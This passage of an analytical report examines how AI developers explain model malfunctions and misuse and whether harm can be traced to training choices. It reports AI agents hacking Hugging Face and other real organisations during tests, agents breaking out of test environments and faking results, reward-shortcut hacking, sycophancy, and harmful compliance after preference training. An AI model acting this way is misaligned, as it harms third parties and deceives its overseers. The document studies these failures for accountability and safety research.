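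METR also reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked in the intended way, which is higher than OpenAI's figure of 22% for tasks without a correct answer. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI's grader did not check the method and could have counted a task as solved when an agent had used another route.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its work. Many transcripts were far too long for its three investigators to read, so they left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, and they can't rule out that those agents misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR also says the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced its judgement during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging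 Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. In this investigation, METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model that led the attack, and its remit excluded training.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

OpenAI had explained a training mistake once before. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, or eager to please. The model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

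In its first account of what had happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said little about the cause beyond that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The problem was already widely known, as about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to the same account. Willison (2025), who blogs about software and AI, called the account relatively thin and said several journalists had already contacted him about the story. OpenAI published a much fuller account on 2 May, which Willison compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

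The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company scores a model's responses during reinforcement learning. It combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

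This is a specific training choice with a plausible mechanism, but OpenAI published no measurements to support the explanation and called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought each change might have played a part. Going back to the earlier version removed the problem, so something in the update was almost certainly responsible. But OpenAI withdrew all the changes at once, so the rollback couldn't show which of them mattered. The explanation therefore stays at level 4.

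OpenAI was more open about human decisions here than after the Hugging Face incident. The standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the update anyway and later called that "the wrong call".

### Grok and Claude

After its chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI published an explanation that blamed a code update rather than training. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* called the statement a rare apology and explanation. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes xAI as saying that the update was to code that feeds into the bot and was "independent of the underlying language model". The update was active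 for 16 hours and left Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. It had reintroduced outdated instructions late on 7 July, according to a longer extract in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*. One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist antisemitic posts*.

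xAI gave a time, a duration and a place in the code. Because the fault lay outside the model, level 3 is the closest match on the scale. It is harder to accept that the model had nothing to do with the outcome. That instruction doesn't mention Hitler, and what a model makes of it must depend partly on the material it learned from and on what its trainers taught it to refuse. Before xAI published its statement, Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, had concluded that Grok's training and its instructions both probably played a role. xAI could have tested its claim by giving the same instructions to a different model and publishing the replies.

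Axios noted that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, both Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. According to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A configuration error can explain how a model reached a real company, but not why it attacked, which training might help explain. Anthropic's answer is at least at level 3, and the independent review it planned with METR could raise it.

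### What the explained cases have in common

| Case | Level | Cause the developer named | Who already knew | What the developer could announce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | 5, narrowly | Rewards for shortcuts, habits from multi-agent training, impossible test tasks | Hugging Face, which had announced a security incident | New graders, closer monitoring, stronger isolation |
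| GPT-4o, April 2025 | 4 | A new reward signal combined with other changes | ChatGPT users and the press | Return to the earlier version, new tests for sycophancy |
| Grok, July 2025 | 3 | Outdated instructions in surrounding code | Users of X and the press | End of the faulty update |
| Claude, disclosed July 2026 | At least 3 | Misconfigured tests | Unclear | An independent review |

None of these developers could blame a criminal, as developers can in a threat report. OpenAI had built the model behind the Hugging Face attack and had chosen and run the test, so a report that omitted OpenAI's own decisions would have contained little.

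In three of the cases, the developer would also have hidden little by staying silent. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and published them a month before OpenAI's report. Millions of people had used the flattering GPT-4o, and anyone on X could read what Grok had posted. Most of the intrusions in Anthropic's threat reports were not publicly known in this way.

Having specific changes or records to examine also helped the developers. OpenAI had a recent update to GPT-4o with a known list of changes, and xAI had a piece of code with a start time. The Hugging Face incident was much harder to investigate, but OpenAI owned the records of both the training and the test. When a model helps somebody write a fraudulent letter, there may be no recent change to examine, and whether a developer could still find a cause in training is partly a technical problem. Once these companies had a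 cause, they could announce a remedy with it, which makes an admission easier to publish.

The faulty versions were also out of use by the time the companies explained them. OpenAI had restored the older GPT-4o before it published its second account. It had also shut down the research model and locked away its weights about a month before the technical report. xAI's bad update lasted less than a day. A misused model usually stays on sale, so a developer that explains which training decision made it comply may be describing a weakness that other criminals can still use.

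These circumstances don't guarantee that a developer will explain training. xAI's case had nearly all of them, but xAI blamed something other than training, perhaps correctly. Developers rarely explain malfunctions of any kind, judging by how few official replies Richards and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Compared with that number, a handful of detailed accounts is weak evidence that developers usually explain malfunctions.

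Both of the real training explanations came from OpenAI, so the contrast with misuse may partly reflect one company's habits. Anthropic's accounts of misuse and malfunctions allow a comparison within one company. Its explanations reached level 2 for three misuse operations and at least level 3 after its own models had attacked real organisations. This fits the idea that developers explain malfunctions more readily than misuse, but the difference is small, and Anthropic did not explain training in either case.

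### Looking for a counterexample

In a clear counterexample, a person would deliberately misuse a model and the developer would then publicly link the model's compliance to a training decision. Grok is the closest case here. In the same week as xAI's apology, the company's owner, Elon Musk, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If users had manipulated Grok into posting hatred, some of the incident would count as misuse, and post-training can make a model too compliant. But Musk named no training decision, and xAI then said that the model was not the cause. Both statements could be true if the outdated instructions made Grok too compliant, in which case neither is about training.

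Training explanations can make sense for misuse as well as malfunctions, so the lack of a clear example must have another cause. Suppose a criminal had directed OpenAI's research model to break into Hugging Face. The rewards for shortcuts and the training in persistence would have helped the criminal just as they helped the agents, and OpenAI could have published the same charts. OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of cooperating agents deliberately, so it may face this situation with a later model.

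Developers also have some of the evidence needed for such an explanation. In its second account of the GPT-4o problem, OpenAI says the safety tests that can block a release focus mostly on direct harms by malicious users. If it keeps the results for each update, it can check whether a new version is more willing than the last to help with fraud. Norvane's level 5 answer relied on the same kind of comparison.

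## Whether misuse can be traced to a training choice

OpenAI found a training cause for the Hugging Face incident by searching the records of its training runs. After a misuse case, a developer may not know whether any training decision mattered. To find out, it would have to test the counterfactual claim that the model would not have given the harmful answer if the developer had made a particular training choice differently.

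The claim is vague until somebody specifies how the training would have differed. Norvane, the invented company, could have given its raters no instruction about refusals, or a milder one, and the two might have led to different results. Chance also matters, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a full answer another. A claim about one harmful answer is therefore about how likely that answer was with the training choice and without it.

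### Retraining the model

The most direct test is to change the choice and retrain the model. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* for a case of harmful compliance in OLMo 2 7B, an openly released model with about 7 billion weights. They compared the model before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a post-training method that teaches a model to favour the answer marked as better in each pair. Before DPO, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests they tried. After DPO, it still refused the plain requests, but it complied 7.6% of the time when the user added a harmless instruction such as a 50-word limit.

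To find the training pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri recorded the model's internal activity for harmful and harmless answers and took the average difference. They then ranked all 378,341 pairs by how closely each pair's effect on the model matched that difference. The pairs near the top included harmful requests where the answer marked as better complied and the other refused. GPT-4o, another AI model, had graded the answers and had apparently rewarded some that it should have marked down.

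They then repeated the DPO stage with changed data. Switching a pair means marking the other answer as the better one.

| Change to the training data | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| 30,000 random pairs removed | 6.67% |
| 30,000 suspect pairs removed | 2.86% |
| 30,000 random pairs switched | 4.96% |
| 30,000 suspect pairs switched | 1.66% |

The suspect pairs clearly mattered. But switching random pairs also cut the rate by about a third, so only part of the drop in the last row comes from picking the right ones.

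This is the kind of evidence that a level 5 answer about misuse would need. It came from outsiders, who could do the work only because OLMo's developer publishes its training data and intermediate versions. Xiao and Aranguri write that no other recent, competitive open model comes with these. Developers of closed models normally have such material for their own models, so lack of access does not prevent them from doing similar work. Still, Xiao and Aranguri traced one pattern of behaviour in one family of models, which is easier than explaining a model's role in a particular crime.

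How much training a developer must repeat to test a choice depends on how early the choice was made. Xiao and Aranguri had to repeat only one stage of post-training. To test a choice about pretraining data, a developer has to train a model from scratch, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights and, for some of them, removed documents that a filter had flagged for dangerous biology from the training data. The filtered models knew much less about those topics and did about as well on everything else. However, they could still use such information if it was in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Whether the training data caused a harmful answer could therefore depend on what was in the prompt.

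A developer could hardly repeat the pretraining of a flagship model for every suspicion.

Retraining also gives different results each time. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for answering one made-up word with another. In three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, the finished model did so in 100%, 40% and 70% of tests. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded attempts lowered the rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of other attempts changed nothing. The results pointed to the correct cause each time, but retraining only once could have given a badly wrong estimate of the size of the effect.

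### Influence functions

No developer can retrain a model once for every example in its data. Influence functions estimate, from the finished model alone, what would have happened if training had left out a single example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training example, q is the text to be explained, such as a harmful answer, and θ stands for the model's final weights. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly. ∇L is the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The ᵀ turns the first gradient from a column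 into a row so that the product is a single number.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient for z gives the direction in which that example pushed the weights. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian estimates how far the weights would shift if z were removed and all the other examples stayed in the training data. Multiplying by the gradient for q converts this shift into a change in how well the model predicts the harmful answer. A large positive score means that the model would have assigned the answer a lower probability without z.

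For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has 49 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. Researchers use approximations, which differ in how much of the curvature they keep.

The formula also relies on assumptions that usually don't hold for large models. For example, it assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train that long, and the usual mathematical corrections change what the formula estimates. Leaving out one example may be the wrong test anyway. If a model learned the same thing from a thousand fraud letters, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so the test would miss their combined effect.

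Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well the method works in practice. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), once with all the data and once without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They kept the test questions that only the model trained on all the data got right, so they knew which sentences had made the difference. Then they looked at the ten training sentences each influence method ranked highest.

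For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the sentences the method picked were of the right kind. The best figure was 51% for two other patterns and 30% for a fourth, although a simple keyword search found that fourth pattern every time. For facts, the best result was 35% with one set of training data and 26% with another. Many of the other sentences were related to the fact. For example, when the fact was that Paris is the capital of France, the method often picked sentences that mentioned only Paris.

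Results for larger models are no better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite research by Ruis and others on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, which found that documents supporting a fact ranked among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. Such a ranking could give an investigator a starting point, but it is poor evidence for publicly accusing a data source. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified data could lead to unwarranted blame.

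Influence functions work better when an investigator already knows what kind of flaw to look for. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that the method could accurately detect raters' biases towards long answers and sycophantic ones with as few as 50 comparison examples.

Tracing is harder in reinforcement learning, where models acquire many of their habits. Nautiyal tested several gradient-based methods on the planted made-up word, and they did four to five times better than chance at finding the responsible part of training. But so did a crude ranking by the size of the gradient, which ignored the behaviour and matched or beat the best method in two of the three runs. The methods had mostly picked out the points in training when the model was learning anything at all. This is one researcher's work on a small model, but it suggests that a developer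 shouldn't trust an influence score for a reward without retraining to check it.

Checking influence estimates also takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes an influence study of a model with only 67 million parameters, whose validation required training 270 models with different groups of data removed. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies have found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting the data.

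Different attribution methods can also point to different training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A developer could do this to blame a data supplier, or someone suing the developer could do it to blame the developer. An influence result is more convincing if the person reporting it named the method before seeing the result.

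### Comparing saved versions

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Running the same test on successive checkpoints shows when a behaviour appeared. This needs no new training, so it takes far less computing power than the other two approaches, provided the developer kept the copies.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used this method on OLMo-3-7B to measure how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, and it stayed roughly level through the reinforcement learning that followed. This is a malfunction rather than misuse, but it shows that the method can link a change in behaviour to a particular training stage.

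The comparison suggested that DPO was responsible but didn't show which part of it. Blank and colleagues trained further versions to find out. About half the pairs came from a recipe in which a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small model wrote every rejected one. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to users. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

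But the cause was spread thinly over the whole set, not concentrated in particular examples. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model wrongly accepting the correction. Blank and colleagues tried the ranking method that had worked for Xiao and Aranguri, but removing as many as 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect.

A developer that searches its data for examples that led to the misuse and finds none can't conclude that training played no part. The decision about which models should write the answers was still a cause, and Blank and colleagues could test it. An explanation of training has to identify a decision, which is sometimes easier than identifying the data through which that decision affected the model.

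### Why misuse is harder to trace

When a model malfunctions, it usually does something nobody wanted, and investigators can look for what in its training rewarded that behavior. But a criminal usually wants the model to do something it routinely does for other customers, such as writing the kind of polite, convincing letter that a bank also needs.

Computer security shows the problem most clearly. Anthropic tested how well its models could find flaws in other people's software, ranking the results from a simple crash (tier 1) to complete control of the program (tier 5). Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each got past tier 2 only once. Claude Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model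 much better at repairing such flaws.

That account is plausible, but outsiders can't verify it. If it is right, the counterfactual test gives a true answer that is not very useful. If Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview less on code, the model would have been worse at attacking software, but also at most of the work people pay for. Thousands of decisions contributed to its skill at attacking software, and few people would call them mistakes.

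Some dangerous skills are more specific. In *Deep Ignorance*, the models trained on filtered data lost knowledge of certain biology topics and little else. If someone used a model for biological harm, its developer might therefore be able to name a decision about training data that made a difference.

When misuse draws on general skills, the more useful question is why the model didn't refuse. A model can be able to do a task and still not do it when asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes a single model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. The form for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has additional protections that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. When somebody misuses such a product, an investigator can examine its refusals and filters rather than the model's abilities. But a model may refuse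 the same kind of request only some of the time, which creates another difficulty.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer changes its post-training because customers complain about needless refusals. It then tests the old and new models on the same requests.

| | Requests | Before the change | After the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests wrongly refused | 1,000,000 | 50,000 (5%) | 20,000 (2%) | 30,000 fewer |
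| Harmful requests answered | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 30 (3%) | 20 more |

The training change prevents 30,000 wrong refusals and adds 20 harmful answers, bringing the total number of harmful answers to 30. One of the 30 then turns up in a police investigation, and a reporter asks whether the change caused it.

If the new version answers every request that the old one answered, 10 of its 30 answers would have happened anyway and 20 are new. With no other information, the answer in the police file then has a 20 in 30 chance, or about 67%, of being due to the change. If the new version refuses some requests that the old one answered, more than 20 of the 30 are new and the chance is higher, reaching 100% if it refuses all 10.

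The claim that the update caused the harmful answer is defensible, because the answer probably would not have existed without the update. A court that asked only whether the claim was more likely than not to be true might accept a probability of 67%.

The statement "No single decision caused it" is also defensible. The harmful answer depended on the pretraining data, earlier training in following instructions, a filter that missed the exchange and the decision to release the model, as well as on the update. Each of these passes the counterfactual test at least as well as the update does. The update didn't teach the model to write letters or make anybody want to defraud people. The developer also can't tell from the totals whether this answer was one of the 20 or one of the 10.

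Whether the update made such cases more common is a different question from whether a single decision was responsible. If a reporter asks the first question, the developer should plainly say yes, because the rate tripled. Replying only that no single decision was responsible would be true, but it would avoid the question.

The update is less likely to explain a user's success if he made many attempts. Suppose a fraudster rephrases his request up to 100 times, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success before the update and 3% after it. His chance of getting an answer is 63% with the old version and 95% with the new one. By the same reasoning as before, the chance that his success is due to the update is about one in three, compared with two in three for a casual user who asked once.

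A developer can often get stronger evidence than these averages. If it has the original request and a copy of the old version, it can send the request to both versions 100 times each. If the old version complied once and the new one 90 times, there would be little doubt that the change between versions made the difference. Xiao and Aranguri compared their two versions this way, with 100 answers to each request. This test would be much harder to run for the long hacking operations in Anthropic's threat reports, because each step depended on how someone else's computer had responded to the previous one.

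This evidence doesn't show whether the change was a mistake. The change prevented 1,500 wrong refusals for every harmful answer it added, which may be reasonable if the harmful answers are clumsy scam letters but terrible if they help somebody make a weapon.

Researchers can test any claim by a developer that it could not have had the benefit without the harm. The DPO stage that made OLMo 2 more compliant with harmful requests also reduced its wrong refusals on a standard test from 14.4% to 6.8%, which looks like such a trade-off. When Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 suspect pairs, harmful compliance fell by more than 60%, while wrong refusals rose only to 9.2%, an increase small enough to be partly chance. Most of the harm in that case came from badly labelled data and wasn't needed to make the model more helpful.

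### Models that others have retrained

The developer of an openly released model may not know how a misused version of it was trained. Anyone can download the weights, train them further and publish the result under a new name, and others can then do the same with that version. Nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues write that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing methods for making a model resist such tampering.

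Suppose someone trains an open model on a few hundred fraud letters until it stops refusing, and a criminal then uses this altered copy. The original developer doesn't know what the later training contained, but it can still give the criminal's request to its own version. If the original refuses and the altered copy complies, the later training likely made the model willing, though its writing skill probably came from the original. The developer can't make this comparison if nobody can find the altered copy.

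Questions about the original developer's choices can remain even after a stranger has retrained a model. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the biology that had been left out, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the post-training protections used for comparison withstood. A developer that releases weights can expect people to retrain them, and it decides before release what knowledge the model contains. If someone else removed the refusals, that may fully explain why a model agreed to help with a biological weapon, but it doesn't explain why the model had the knowledge to do so.

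### What a developer can say without proof

A developer that can't prove a cause can still publish what it changed, when it changed it and what its tests showed. OpenAI did part of this when it named the changes in the faulty GPT-4o update, although Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI.

The developer in the worked example could write: "On 3 June we released a version trained to refuse less. In our tests, wrong refusals fell from 5% to 2% and harmful answers rose from 1% to 3%. We don't know whether the earlier version would have refused this request." This would be at least a level 4 answer, and adding results from testing the actual request on both versions could raise it to level 5. The developer can support everything in this answer. "We can't know what caused this" may be just as honest, but it leaves out everything the developer does know. A developer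 may also have its own reasons for not wanting to find out more.

A statement that traces misuse to a training choice depends on records made before the incident. Sidhu and colleagues list what investigators may need besides technical logs, including changes to design decisions after release, documented safeguards, and how staff approved decisions or raised concerns with their superiors. A developer that kept the old checkpoint but didn't record the reason for replacing it could measure the effect of the change and still be unable to explain why it made the change.

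Accurate test results can also give false reassurance. The weakness in OLMo 2 showed up only when a user attached a harmless instruction to a harmful request, and standard safety tests use the harmful request alone. A developer whose model had such a weakness could publish accurate figures showing almost no harmful compliance. If the developer also said which stage of training had changed, and the older version was still available, outsiders could at least try the requests that the developer's tests had missed.

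## Why silence can be the better choice for a developer

A developer that has traced a misuse case to a training decision must still decide whether to publish the finding. Economists have studied such decisions since around 1980, mostly for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Their best-known result, that a seller gains nothing by keeping quiet, seems to describe AI developers poorly. The result depends on a few assumptions, and knowing which of them fail after a misuse case helps explain when a self-interested developer will speak.

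### Why hiding bad news should fail

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted the apples inside. He can't lie, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they can conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the lowest number that fits his words, so his best choice is to tell them the true number.

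In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves much the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't misreport them. He calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Economists call the result unravelling, because silence stops helping one group of sellers after another.

To apply this to AI, let x be how well the true explanation of a misuse case reflects on the developer, from 0 (very badly) to 1 (very well), with every value equally likely. An x near 1 might mean that the criminal used a trick no tester could have foreseen. Norvane, the invented company that told its raters to mark down refusals, might have an x of 0.3.

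If every developer stayed silent, the audience could only assume that each one was average, at 0.5. Developers above 0.5 would then gain by explaining. Once they do, the silent ones are all below 0.5, and the audience lowers its estimate of them to 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5, including Norvane, then gain by explaining, and the estimate for the rest falls to 0.125. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by explaining.

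The argument holds only if disclosure has no downside for the developer, statements are truthful and easy to check, and the audience knows that the developer has the facts. After a misuse case, all of these conditions are doubtful.

### When an explanation costs something

Jovanovic, in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), and Robert Verrecchia, a year later, studied what happens when disclosure has a cost, c, measured on the same scale as x. A developer ends up with x − c if it explains, and with whatever value the audience assigns to silent developers if it doesn't.

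Let T be the value of x at which the two options are equally good. Developers below T stay silent, and since they are spread evenly between 0 and T, the audience values silence at their average, T/2. At the threshold:

T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

With c = 0.2, developers below 0.4 stay silent and the audience values silence at 0.2. Norvane would be left with only 0.1 if it explained, so it stays silent even though everybody knows it has the answer. The audience judges silent developers correctly on average, but it can't tell Norvane from companies with worse explanations. If c reaches 0.5, no developer explains, which follows from a general condition in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

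Lawsuits, competitors and the risk of helping other attackers can all add a lot to c. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) discuss models that companies use internally, but the concerns they list also apply to misuse. Disclosure can reveal a company's methods to rivals and attract attention from the public and regulators. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues argue that developers can avoid most of this by publishing summaries and giving the details to trusted outsiders in confidence. For a misuse case, a summary would lower c, but it would usually leave out the evidence that separates a level 5 answer from a level 4 one.

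The cost of explaining can fall with time. Zhu points out in *Verrecchia (1983)* that this lowers the threshold too, which might explain why companies release some information late. If c drops from 0.2 to 0.1 because Norvane has retired the faulty version, the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.2, and Norvane now prefers to explain. This fits OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face incident, when it locked away the research model's weights about a month before it published its technical report. A developer that says nothing in the first week may therefore only be postponing its explanation.

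A company that expects many incidents has another reason to keep quiet. Smith notes that a firm with disclosure costs would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. With c = 0.2, a developer explains 60% of its cases at a cost of 0.2 each, so it averages 0.38 per case. If it never explained any case, and the audience knew this, the audience would learn nothing from its silence and would assume 0.5 every time. "We do not comment on individual cases" can work as such a commitment, provided the company also stays silent when an explanation would make it look good. OpenAI could hardly claim to have this policy now, after explaining both the Hugging Face incident and the sycophantic GPT-4o.

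A choice that is good for the developer may still be bad for everyone else. Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is best for society, though he warned that this seemed to depend on special features of his analysis, particularly the assumption that nobody can misrepresent the facts. Smith adds that disclosure may benefit others when it hurts the discloser by giving away useful knowledge. Knowledge of a training mistake that other developers could avoid seems to be of that kind.

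### When the audience doubts that the developer knows

Unravelling also fails if the developer might have nothing to tell. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argues that investors can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news, which is why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt their firm's future earnings. Smith sets out this argument in detail.

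Let p be the probability, as the audience sees it, that the developer knows the cause, and suppose for now that disclosure is free. The audience can meet two kinds of silent developer. With probability 1 − p, the developer doesn't know the cause, and its average x is 0.5. With probability pT, it knows the cause and has an x below the threshold, with an average of T/2. The audience values silence at the weighted average, and at the threshold this must equal T:

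T = [(1 − p)/2 + pT²/2] / [(1 − p) + pT]

Multiplying out gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is T = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). For p = 0.5, T is 0.707/1.707, or about 0.41. For p = 0.9, T is 0.316/1.316, or about 0.24. Norvane, at 0.3, therefore stays silent when p is 0.5 and explains when p is 0.9.

The table combines both obstacles. Its last two rows use the same equation with T − c on the left instead of T.

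| Cost c | Chance p that the developer knows | An informed developer stays silent if x is below | Developers that say nothing | Share of those that know the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Almost none | – |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 40% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 54% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 81% | 39% |

The last column shows that whether silence is suspicious depends heavily on p, the probability that the developer could find the cause. At p = 0.5 and no cost, seven developers in ten say nothing, but fewer than a third of them are hiding anything. At p = 0.9, about two thirds of the silent developers are hiding something.

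Misuse is hard to trace to a training choice, especially when records are missing or an update changed several things at once. This makes it easier to believe a developer that says "we don't know". Ezell and colleagues lend support to that answer by arguing that researchers still have only a preliminary understanding of how some design choices lead to harmful behaviour. The answer is harder to believe from a developer that has investigated successfully before. To explain the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched records of millions of its models' attempts, which made it harder for the company to suggest that it couldn't search them after a fraud.

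In this simple case, a developer has no reason to avoid investigating just so it can honestly say it doesn't know. If it investigates quietly, it can publish a flattering result and withhold a bad one, so it is no worse off than if it had never looked. Deliberate ignorance benefits the developer only when investigating is expensive or when the findings could get out, for instance through a court, a regulator or an employee.

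### When outsiders can't check the explanation

Grossman limits his argument to statements that buyers can easily verify afterwards. Patients can check which medical school a doctor attended, but "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to check, and explaining his research to them properly might take four years of medical training. If a seller won't guarantee a claim, buyers treat it as if he had said nothing.

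Most training explanations, like the doctor's research, are hard for outsiders to check. They can't look up what Norvane told its raters, and few people could judge a chart from a reinforcement learning run. A developer with a flattering explanation may therefore gain little by publishing it, because a sceptical reader would expect a guilty company to write the same thing. If so, even some developers near the top of the scale will stay silent.

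An outside investigator can make a developer's explanation believable, or confirm that the developer searched properly and found no cause. Smith stresses that in Dye's theory, a manager who has no information cannot credibly say so. But the investigator must be allowed to examine training. METR could do neither for OpenAI's training explanation in its report on the Hugging Face incident, because the report's remit excluded training.

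The developer's cost, c, may also be lower if it shares its findings in confidence with an investigator instead of publishing them. If the investigator later publishes a conclusion without the secrets behind it, readers could get some of the benefit at that lower cost.

### Victims, leaks and resignations

A victim's own report mostly changes what the audience believes about p. When Hugging Face announced its security incident, nobody outside OpenAI, including Hugging Face, could have known how the models involved had been trained. But once the public knew that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack, it could expect OpenAI to look for the cause. Delangue's public request for details then made OpenAI's continued silence more noticeable. The victims in Anthropic's threat reports are mostly anonymous, so few can publicly ask how Claude came to help their attackers.

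Silence can be the better choice even when the facts are likely to leak. Suppose Norvane, with x = 0.3 and c = 0.2, thinks there is a 50% chance that the facts will come out anyway, in which case it bears the cost too. If they do, it ends up with 0.1, the same as if it had explained. If they don't, it keeps 0.2. Silence therefore brings 0.15 on average, which is more than the 0.1 from explaining. The risk of a leak changes the decision only if people would think worse of Norvane for having hidden the facts, and in this example that extra penalty must exceed 0.1.

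Schaefer (2022), who added leaks to a version of Dye's theory, also finds that their effect on disclosure is ambiguous. More frequent leaks make it harder for managers to hide what they know. But they also make investors think better of a company about which nothing has leaked, which gives managers with bad news more reason to stay silent. Managers who care about the long-term share price have less to fear from a leak than those who care about the short-term price, because they can still disclose afterwards. A developer can similarly publish an account with little detail first and a fuller one if the criticism continues. OpenAI published its two accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o in that order, though it may simply have needed the extra days to investigate.

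Employees can also create pressure without leaking anything. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned two days before the company published its latest threat report. According to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. His reported complaint drew attention to Anthropic's conduct, but it was about the direction of the whole industry and did not explain how any misused model was trained. A resignation like this may lead the public to suspect that staff know more than the company admits, but it provides no facts about a particular case unless the person leaving is willing and legally free to share them.

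### Choosing which facts to publish

In practice, developers publish some facts about a model's training and leave out others, rather than explaining everything or saying nothing. Milgrom considers a salesman who has more facts than a buyer can take in. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

A news story about a threat report also has room for only a few facts. Those in WDBO's story are informative, and nearly all of them concern what users tried to do. One user asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, a request Anthropic says its systems blocked. The story also covers networks of false social media accounts and a covert attempt to copy Claude's abilities.

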